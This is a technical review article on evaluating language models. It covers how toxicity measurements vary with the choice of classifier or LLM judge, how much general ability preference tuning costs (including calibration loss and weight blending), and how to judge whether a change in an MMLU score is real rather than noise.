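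| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 categories fixed by OpenAI | A default model that OpenAI can change, and a dated version from 2024 | Better accuracy than its predecessor across 40 |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | A written policy that the user can supply | Weights to download; the user must record the policy | Depends on the model |
| LLM judge | Instructions that the user writes | The user must record the model and prompt; a provider can withdraw a hosted model | Depends on the model |

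Detoxify's scores are the closest in meaning to Perspective's. According to Hanu and Thewlis's *Detoxify*, it was trained on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. Anyone can keep a copy of the weights and get the same scores years later. But the name alone doesn't identify the classifier, because there are separate original, "unbiased" and multilingual models, and the developers replaced the multilingual model's weights in October 2021. According to the page for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the copies on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also give different results from the Detoxify library. Detoxify supports Turkish, which Perspective did not, but it doesn't support German.

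OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no general toxicity score. Its categories include harassment, hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on committing illicit acts. It can therefore flag polite instructions for a crime, which a toxicity classifier would miss. It can also flag safe answers, and OpenAI cautions that this may happen when a refusal discusses the harmful subject. A developer who compared two chat models by their flag rates could therefore rate the one that explains its refusals as less safe.

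Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI offers only one model name and may change the model behind it. This is slightly too harsh, because OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists a version dated September 2024 that researchers can cite. OpenAI's guide for the default model does warn that users may need to recalibrate after upgrades. OpenAI's forum post *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* is more reassuring. It says old thresholds should work much the same with new models because OpenAI calibrates the scores. Even if that is right, calibration applies to groups of texts, so two calibrated classifiers can flag equal numbers of texts and still disagree about which ones.

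Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open guard models from Meta and Google, let the user state in the prompt what counts as harmful. This makes the definition explicit and lets a team fit it to the product. But two teams with the same guard model may be measuring different things. Hartmann and colleagues see no sign that researchers keep track of prompts better than Jigsaw kept track of its models. They conclude that no available classifier combines proper versioning with a clear statement of what it measures.

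LLM judges have the same weakness and can also vary from run to run. When Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 relabel about 60,000 news comments in a later batch, 2.4% of its verdicts changed, which is a small source of error compared with the choice of model.

### How well the new labellers agree with people

Software alone can't show which replacement is right, so researchers compare each one's labels with human labels. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, from November 2026, made this comparison on 766 Reddit posts, about half from communities devoted to the conflict over AI and half from general AI forums. Three researchers labelled every post using Perspective's definition of toxicity and settled disagreements through discussion. They labelled 112 posts (14.6%) as toxic. Eight language models, including GPT-5.4-mini, then labelled the posts by the same rules.

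In the table, precision is the share of a model's flags that were right, and recall is the share of toxic posts it caught. The last column, derived from these two figures, shows the toxicity rate a study would report if it relied on that model.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 17% |
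| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 20% |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 8% |

The best kappa, 0.72, is a good result. The three researchers' agreement before discussion was 0.69 on the more contentious half of the posts, by a related measure for several labellers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the model's figure also covers the general forums, where the researchers agreed on nearly every post.

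The spread in the last column is a bigger problem for comparisons. With the same posts and rules, the measured toxicity rate ranges from 8% to 29% depending on the labeller. A team that switched its labeller from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.4-mini between two versions of its chatbot could see measured toxicity almost halve even if the chatbot's behaviour hadn't changed.

The test did not include Perspective, Detoxify or a guard model. Two months earlier, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, had compared Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint with language models. Its dataset was 4,308 labelled posts about video games from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo, most of them by fans of romance games. The best language-model detector reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.82 on Weibo and 0.78 on Reddit, well ahead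 of both older services. The posts were hard for general tools because about 40% of the distinct toxic expressions on Weibo used slang, abbreviations or altered spellings. The annotators also did not count swearing or strong dissatisfaction as toxic unless it came with a direct attack, a rule that a developer can write into a language model's prompt but not into Perspective.

Language models did much worse on the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, where Haiku and other models flagged too many comments as toxic. Crowd raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while the small open model Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a sample of the comments. Both models used the same question and definitions as the raters.

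Adjusting each labeller's threshold until it flags as many comments as people do makes the overall rates equal but can leave comparisons between groups of texts wrong. Yue and Vance tested this by measuring how toxicity changes with each further level of reply in a discussion. In their sample, the crowd's labels showed toxicity falling by 0.16 percentage points per level. With thresholds matched to the crowd's rate, labels from Google's Gemma 3 showed a fall of 0.22 points and Haiku's showed a rise of 0.23, although Haiku agreed better with the crowd overall (kappa of 0.31, against 0.26 for Gemma).

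Higher agreement would not rule this out. Yue and Vance proved that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 and the right overall rate could still produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65 on the full set of comments, depending on where the remaining errors are. A comparison between two chatbots can go wrong in the same way if the errors are concentrated in one model's style of writing.

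## Does preference tuning lower scores on general benchmarks?

Preference tuning adjusts the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so it can unintentionally damage other abilities. Researchers call this damage the alignment tax and usually measure it as the fall in a model's score on general tests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Measurements since then range from large losses to small gains, partly because some studies start from a raw pretrained model and others from a finished chat model. Many also include the effects of supervised fine-tuning, the training on written examples that usually comes before preference tuning.

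### What InstructGPT lost

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI reported scores for each stage of InstructGPT's training. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores in few-shot tests, where the prompt includes worked examples. F1 and BLEU measure how closely a model's words match a reference answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining updates |
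|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about facts in a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest ending | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| RTE, judging whether a conclusion follows | 61.4% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

By the end of PPO, the model's SQuADv2 score had fallen by a quarter and its translation score by a third, while its RTE score had risen.

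The last column shows OpenAI's repair. During reinforcement learning, the team also trained the model to keep predicting text from its original pretraining data, which adds this term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets its weight. A $\gamma$ of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. The extra updates doubled the training time but didn't noticeably change contractors' ratings. They eliminated the deficit relative to GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag but not on DROP or translation, although the SQuADv2 score without worked examples was still below GPT-3's, at 59.9 against 64.3.

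When OpenAI raised the KL penalty to 100 times its default on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, reading scores still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on answers to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. It therefore does little to preserve skills that those prompts rarely use. A low KL divergence on the training prompts does not guarantee that a model has kept its other abilities.

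### Why larger models seemed to gain

Anthropic got a more encouraging result the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it reported average accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, for models of many sizes. Small models lost a lot of accuracy after the training. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters became more accurate when they saw only the question, and stayed about as accurate when they also saw worked examples. Anthropic called these gains "alignment bonuses".

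InstructGPT's scores fell even at 175 billion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation. The choice of tests probably matters too. OpenAI's worst losses came on tests where the model writes its own answer, while most of Anthropic's tests were multiple-choice. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which requires a written answer. The Anthropic team adds that its preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training answers were closer to what the large models would have written anyway than to what the small models would have.

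The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found almost no change in exam performance after preference tuning. On the multiple-choice parts of its exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, although scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI measured the report's MMLU score of 86.4% on the base model, so it doesn't show the effect of tuning.

### Three explanations for a changed score

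Training may have overwritten weights that an ability depended on. This is what researchers mean by catastrophic forgetting, and it is a real loss.

A score can also fall because the model now answers in a style that the test penalises. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". If a chat model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44," all three reference words appear in the reply, but only 3 of the reply's 12 words appear in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two shares, 1 and 0.25, so the reply scores only 0.40 even though it is correct.

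In InstructGPT's results, supervised fine-tuning cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt had no worked examples. With four examples, the fine-tuned model scored 35.9, slightly more than GPT-3, so it could still do the task once it had seen what an answer should look like. After PPO, worked examples raised the score only to 27.8, so PPO either reduced the model's ability to do the task or gave it a habit that four examples couldn't override.

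Tuning can also raise a score by bringing out ability that the base model already had. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Worked examples in the prompt solve this problem without any training, which would explain why the gains of Anthropic's large models disappeared in few-shot tests. Similarly, preference tuning on ordinary conversation raised the scores of Anthropic's large code models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but a suitable prompt raised the untuned models' scores slightly more.

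### Supervised fine-tuning does more damage than DPO

The CapTrack study by Thede and colleagues measures the effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO separately. Under matched training conditions, the average loss across capabilities was 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning and 2.7% for DPO. The seven starting models were already instruction-tuned, so these losses reflect further tuning rather than a model's first alignment.

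Direct preference optimization (DPO) largely preserved factual knowledge, while supervised fine-tuning on legal data lowered scores in this area by 4.3% for the Llama models and 11.3% for the Gemma models, mainly in mathematics and code. Multilingual performance fell further, by about 9% in some models after DPO and by as much as 29.4% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO also made Llama models refuse unsafe requests 7.1% less often, although nobody had trained them to be less cautious.

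The models' default behavior changed most. After supervised fine-tuning, the Gemma models were 54.9% less likely to attempt tasks with missing information, and answers from both Gemma and Llama became more than a third shorter. CapTrack counts such changes as forgetting, but Thede and colleagues acknowledge that whether some of them are undesirable depends on the application. A law firm, for example, might well prefer short answers and a model that doesn't guess.

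Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning often recovered some of the lost performance. For Llama, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Larger models were not consistently more stable, unlike in Anthropic's 2022 result. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method also tested on medium-sized models, had an average performance loss similar to DPO's, but some models lost more of their ability to follow instructions and required formats.

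### Which preference pairs cause the loss

DPO can do considerably more harm than CapTrack's average suggests. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) tuned two finished chat models on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's 2022 preference data. They compared training on all 43,835 pairs with training on a random 5% and on a 5% selected to limit forgetting.

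| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% | Qwen2.5-7B, before | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| IFEval, instructions that software can check | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 70.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 64.6 | 84.2 | 79.3 |
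| GSM8K | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Average | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 79.2 |

MMLU scores changed much less than some of the others, so a team that tracked only MMLU would have missed larger losses elsewhere. Llama lost 2.6 points on MMLU, but 9.9 on IFEval and 8.6 on GSM8K. Qwen lost only half a point on MMLU but 6 on IFEval.

Much of the drop in benchmark scores came from the amount of training. Training on the full data took about 1,000 updates, while training on a random 5% of it took about 50. The shorter run reduced Llama's average drop from 5.4 points to 2.1 and kept 84% of the improvement in ranking preference pairs. Any method for reducing the drop should therefore have to do better than a shorter run.

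The selection method did beat it, with an average loss of 0.9 points and a larger improvement in ranking than the full data gave. It avoids pairs in which the starting model already finds one answer much more probable per token than the other. If the model already favours the preferred answer, it learns little from the pair, but its weights still change. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, training has to reverse a strong preference. Kim and colleagues tested this by sorting the pairs into fifths and training a separate Llama model on each. Training on the fifth with the smallest gaps lowered general ability by 0.08 points, while training on the fifth with the riskiest gaps lowered it by 3.48 points and improved ranking only about half as much. The method also avoids pairs whose answers differ greatly in length or whose vocabulary resembles that of the general tests.

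The experiment has two limitations. The answers in the preference pairs came from Anthropic's 2022 models, which are much older than Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and pairs written by the models being tuned might lower benchmark scores less. Kim and colleagues also measured alignment by how often the tuned model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a similar ranking measure is a poor indicator of the quality of what a DPO-trained model writes.

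### Lost calibration

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less reliable if its calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, gets worse. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

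Researchers usually summarise this as expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of answers $n_b$ out of $N$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

OpenAI found that post-training significantly worsened GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, while its average exam score stayed about the same. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of newer open models from Google and Alibaba on MMLU-Pro and found the same pattern.

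| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

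Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, by three points at most. Calibration error rose at least fivefold in every model. The released versions had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

The KL-penalised objective reweights answers by a factor of $e^{r/\tau}$, which suggests how preference tuning could worsen calibration. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 40% and the other three options 20% each, and that A is right 40% of the time. If the reward for A is 0.3 higher than for the other options and $\tau$ is 0.1, the probability of A rises to 93%. The model still chooses A and is still right 40% of the time, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.53. An MMLU score depends only on which option the model chooses, so it would stay the same.

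The tuned model may still hold some of the lost information about its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words or numbers was much better calibrated than the probabilities it gave to its answers. Part of the damage therefore affects only the answer probabilities, which most calibration tests use to measure confidence.

### Less varied answers

The same sharpening makes a model's answers less varied. Anthropic noticed this when it tried to test for gender bias with openings such as "The CEO was a". The tuned models were less than a tenth as likely as the untuned ones to continue with a gendered word, which left too few usable answers, so the team had to redesign the test.

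Less varied output is a drawback for stories or brainstorming, but does no harm when a question has one right answer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback made answers less diverse but helped models handle unfamiliar prompts. They compared PPO, DPO and two related methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. Overall diversity was similar for all the methods, although a measure based on meaning showed some differences. Switching between these methods is therefore unlikely to restore much variety.

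### Averaging the weights from before and after

A team that has both versions of a model can blend them without further training. If $\theta_{\text{before}}$ and $\theta_{\text{after}}$ are the weights before and after tuning, the simplest blend is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared averaging with many other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model that had lost a good deal of ability during reinforcement learning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the losses were in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, much as with InstructGPT. Remedies that reduced forgetting also tended to reduce the reward, and averaging gave the best compromise between retaining abilities and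 keeping the reward high. They improved on averaging by choosing a different $\lambda$ for different layers, and extended the results to Mistral-7B.

Hu and colleagues used blending to recover calibration. Their main method follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. These are their results for Gemma-3-12B:

| Share of tuned weights ($\lambda$) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error, MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | Safety score, ToxiGen |
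|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, an even blend of the base and tuned models was more accurate than either one and had half the tuned model's calibration error. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers, the best blend scored 20.4, against 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model.

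Hu and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off and suggest 0.5 as a default, but that would be a poor setting for a chat assistant because it lowers the IFEval score by 30 points and removes all of the safety gain on ToxiGen. Even 0.9, which leaves the other abilities nearly intact, removes about two-thirds of the safety gain. Hu and colleagues also argue that no blend is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this, since the blends scored 57.8 to 59.3 on ToxiGen and the base model scored 60.3. A developer who releases a blend in place of the tuned model also has to compare its safety with the tuned model's.

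Thede and colleagues also found a trade-off. Blending fine-tuned legal models with the original models reduced forgetting but lost some of the improvement on legal tasks. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, had the same drawback.

### Safety training and reasoning

Safety training can also lower the benchmark scores of models that reason at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models trained first to reason and then to be safe. The reasoning stage made the models less safe. Safety training then reduced harmful answers but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on a dataset of direct refusals restored more safety than training on SafeChain, a dataset written by a DeepSeek reasoning model, but it also lowered accuracy more.

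The researchers suspected that a model loses less ability when the safety data resembles its own output. SafeChain did seem to do less damage to a related DeepSeek model, but it also reduced that model's harmful answers less, so the trade-off remained. The survey describes this safety stage as fine-tuning on datasets, so the result is better evidence about supervised training than about preference tuning.

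Newer methods are designed to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* mentions one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) limits supervised training to a warm-up, then uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples with rewards that software can verify.

### Can alignment training make a model more capable?

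*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that some alignment methods make models more capable overall. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Every leading laboratory adopted it, including some with little apparent interest in safety, because the tuned models were much more useful. The essay also cites OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was both more capable and harder to jailbreak than its predecessors.

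There is a strong argument that tuning makes models more useful. Few people would choose a base model as an assistant, and tuning raised Gemma's IFEval score from 19% to 77% in the table above. The GPT-4 report also found large gains from tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Janiak and colleagues found that DPO and a related method kept LLaMA-7B more factual on unfamiliar prompts than supervised fine-tuning alone did. The evidence that tuning adds knowledge or skill is weaker, since Anthropic's gains disappeared once the untuned models were given worked examples.

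Replies to the essay object that it credits alignment with gains that come from training for helpfulness. A developer could reward only helpfulness, not harmlessness, and the model would probably be at least as capable as one trained for both. On this view, the alignment tax is the difference in capability between those two models, which a comparison with the base model can't measure. Nearly all the studies described here compare a model with an earlier version of itself, so they can show how the whole course of training changed its scores, but not how much of the change came from safety training.

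## When does a change in an MMLU score reflect a change in ability?

A tuned model's MMLU score can fall because the model has lost knowledge, changed its style of answering or started to favour a different option letter, or just by chance. The score can also stay level while hundreds of individual answers change.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for American medical licensing exams. In one law question, the model must decide whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages after he ignores a "No salesmen" sign and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. Every question has four options, so random guessing averages 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score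 about 89.8%. The version in common use has 14,042 test questions, with at least 100 in each subject.

### Two ways to mark an answer

Hendrycks and colleagues scored MMLU using the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. The prompt gives the question and its options and ends with "Answer:". The most probable letter among A, B, C and D counts as the model's answer. The other common method lets the model write a reply and searches the text for a letter.

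Scoring a chat model by its first-token probabilities can misjudge it. Suppose the right answer is B, but tuning has taught the model to reply in full sentences, so it begins with "The" 97% of the time. The four answer letters share at most the remaining 3%, with perhaps 1.2% for A and 0.9% for B. The software records A, even if the model's full sentence would have chosen B. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented what instruction-tuned models wrote, especially on sensitive topics where a refusal was likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more stable than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions. The first token matched the text in only one of the models it tested, Mistral, and there the two methods were about equally stable.

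Reading the generated text causes other errors. In an example from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the model ranked the right letter above the other three, but its most probable next token was "Zygote". This answer is marked correct if only the four letters' probabilities are compared, but wrong if the generated text is read. The score also depends on the software that extracts the answer from the text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only this filter in a test of one model on the GSM8K maths problems, and accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output.

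A tuned model may also decline to answer, for example when a virology question resembles a request for dangerous information. If the software finds no answer letter in 3% of replies, and the model would have got 70% of those questions right, the score falls by 2.1 points even though the model has lost no knowledge.

Some published changes in MMLU scores do not seem to reflect a change in ability. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) report that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on the human sexuality questions in Stanford's HELM benchmark and 94% on a subset they had checked for errors. They attribute changes like this to faulty questions, but blocked or unreadable answers in the HELM run are a likelier cause. Removing faulty questions could raise the score from 37% to 94% only if at least 61% of the questions were faulty, which is more than they found in any subject.

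To tell whether a model has lost knowledge or is only losing marks for how it presents its answers, a team can compute both the text score and the letter score and count the replies that contain no letter. If the text score falls while the letter score holds, the team should check the replies first. Thede and colleagues measure this problem separately by asking for MMLU-Pro answers in a fixed format and recording the share that software can parse. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes models specialised for code that might answer a question about a US president and then continue with a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

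### The same model under different set-ups

Two MMLU scores are comparable only if they come from the same set-up. Hugging Face ran LLaMA-65B through three public versions of the test. It scored 63.6% and 63.7% in two of them and 48.8% in the third, which compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Falcon-40B scored higher than LLaMA-65B in the third version and lower in the other two. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that developers were reporting scores from non-standard prompts, which made the scores hard to compare.

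A team that tests its own model before and after tuning can keep the set-up fixed. This removes the problem only if tuning doesn't change how the model responds to the set-up, and there is good evidence that it may. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) rearranged the options so that the right answer always had the same letter. The table shows their results for two Llama 2 models and the chat versions that Meta tuned from them.

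| Model | Standard test | Right answer always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.4% | 30.8% | 69.4% | 50.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4% | 56.5% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 61.1% | 41.8% | 62.2% | 75.1% | 57.7% |

The small base model favoured A, and its chat version favoured B. Tuning therefore seems to have lowered the small model's score by 36 points when every right answer is at A, and raised it by 39 when every right answer is at B. MMLU's right answers are spread over all four letters, so most of the effect of these preferences cancels out. Averaged over the four positions, the small model gained 5.5 points and the large one lost 5.9. On the standard test, the small model gained 4.6 points and the large one lost 4.3, so the direction was correct in both cases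 and the size was roughly correct.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 11 models and found that changing the option order, option symbols or scoring method moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking. Leaving out the subject name, or writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", made little difference. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) found that shuffling the contents of the options lowered the score of every model they tested, some more than others.

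Newer models are still sensitive to the set-up. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 questions from MMLU and three other tests under 26 set-ups, all of a kind that evaluators use. Gemma 4 31B, the best model under the standard set-up, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the set-up. The scoring method mattered most. On average, models got 60% of the questions right under every option order, 40% under every prompt format, and 31% under both scoring methods. Part of the difference between scoring methods probably reflects a harder task, because in the likelihood set-ups the model scores each answer without seeing the options side by side. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up, though two of them did so only once, one by a single question and the other by three.

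### Is the change larger than chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that its designers might have asked. For a score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}\,(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

An MMLU score of 70% on 14,042 questions has a standard error of 0.39 percentage points. The same score on a subject with 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, so its 95% interval runs from 61% to 79%.

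Suppose the score falls from 70% to 69% after tuning. If different questions had produced the two scores, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.55 points, and a fall of 1 point could easily be chance. But both versions of the model answered the same questions, and a team can use this by comparing the answers one by one. If a share $p_{10}$ of the answers went from right to wrong and a share $p_{01}$ from wrong to right, the paired standard error is

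$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{10} + p_{01} - (p_{10} - p_{01})^2}{n}}$$

With 3.5% of answers changing from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is 0.21 points. The one-point fall is now nearly five standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.4 points. The team can calculate this from the saved answers without extra test runs.

Scores on single subjects remain noisy even with pairing. With the same rates of change, the standard error for 100 questions is 2.4 points. A team that checks all 57 subjects should expect about three significant changes by chance, so a fall in one subject is a reason to test that subject with new questions.

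Written answers add another source of error, because a model that samples its words may answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example by Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score. Repeats can remove at most two-thirds of the original variance, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

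Averaging helps even more in a paired comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that once he paired the models' results by question, the noise from sampled answers was larger than the noise from the choice of questions in most tests. He compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. Without pairing, the difference between the runs could not be distinguished from noise. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, and when he also averaged each task's results over five neighbouring checkpoints, it rose to 3.5. Wang also points out that the wobble in a training curve, which teams often use to judge noise, omits the error from the choice of questions because every point on the curve uses the same ones.

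The simple formula also fails when questions come in groups. MGSM, a maths test, repeats the same 250 problems in ten languages, and Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error 1.9 times as large. Global MMLU, which has the same questions in 42 languages, would need a similar correction. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing this year found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the 0.21 points above were 60% too small, the correct figure would be 0.52, and the 1-point fall would no longer be clearly significant. MMLU marked by letter probabilities should be affected less than most tests, since it doesn't use sampled text or an LLM judge.

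Even a clear result applies only to the checkpoint the team tested. A second training run with a different random seed might not produce the same fall in score, so the team would need repeated runs to determine whether the tuning recipe caused it.

### Level scores and changed answers

If 3% of the answers turn wrong and another 3% turn right, the MMLU score doesn't change, but more than 800 answers do. Researchers who compress models, for example by storing the weights less precisely, have documented this well. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less while 5% or more of the answers flipped. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and found that the typical share of changed answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128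 of those the two models got different questions right. He also compared two compressed versions of one model on GSM8K. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but the first version alone solved 9.12% of the problems and the second alone solved 8.54%.

Some answers change between right and wrong only because the model is guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% because it knows 60% of the answers and guesses the other 40%, getting a quarter of those right. If training leaves its knowledge intact but makes it guess afresh, three-quarters of its lucky guesses turn wrong, which is 7.5% of the test, and a quarter of its unlucky guesses turn right, which is also 7.5%. The score stays at 70%, even though 15% of the answers have switched between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that as many answers turn right as turn wrong, and describes this as hard to explain because a changed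 wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of landing on the right option. Guessing explains it. In the example, three times as many wrong answers change as right ones, which offsets the one-in-three chance.

Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these lucky changes. For a test with $k$ options, they take the share of answers that turned from right to wrong by chance to be

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar{a}_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar{a}_{\text{after}}\big)$$

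where $\bar{a}$ is accuracy. The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the model's error rate afterwards. In the example this gives only 3%, not 7.5%, because the formula applies the model's overall error rate of 30% to questions on which it is guessing and would be wrong 75% of the time. The corrected figures may therefore still overstate forgetting.

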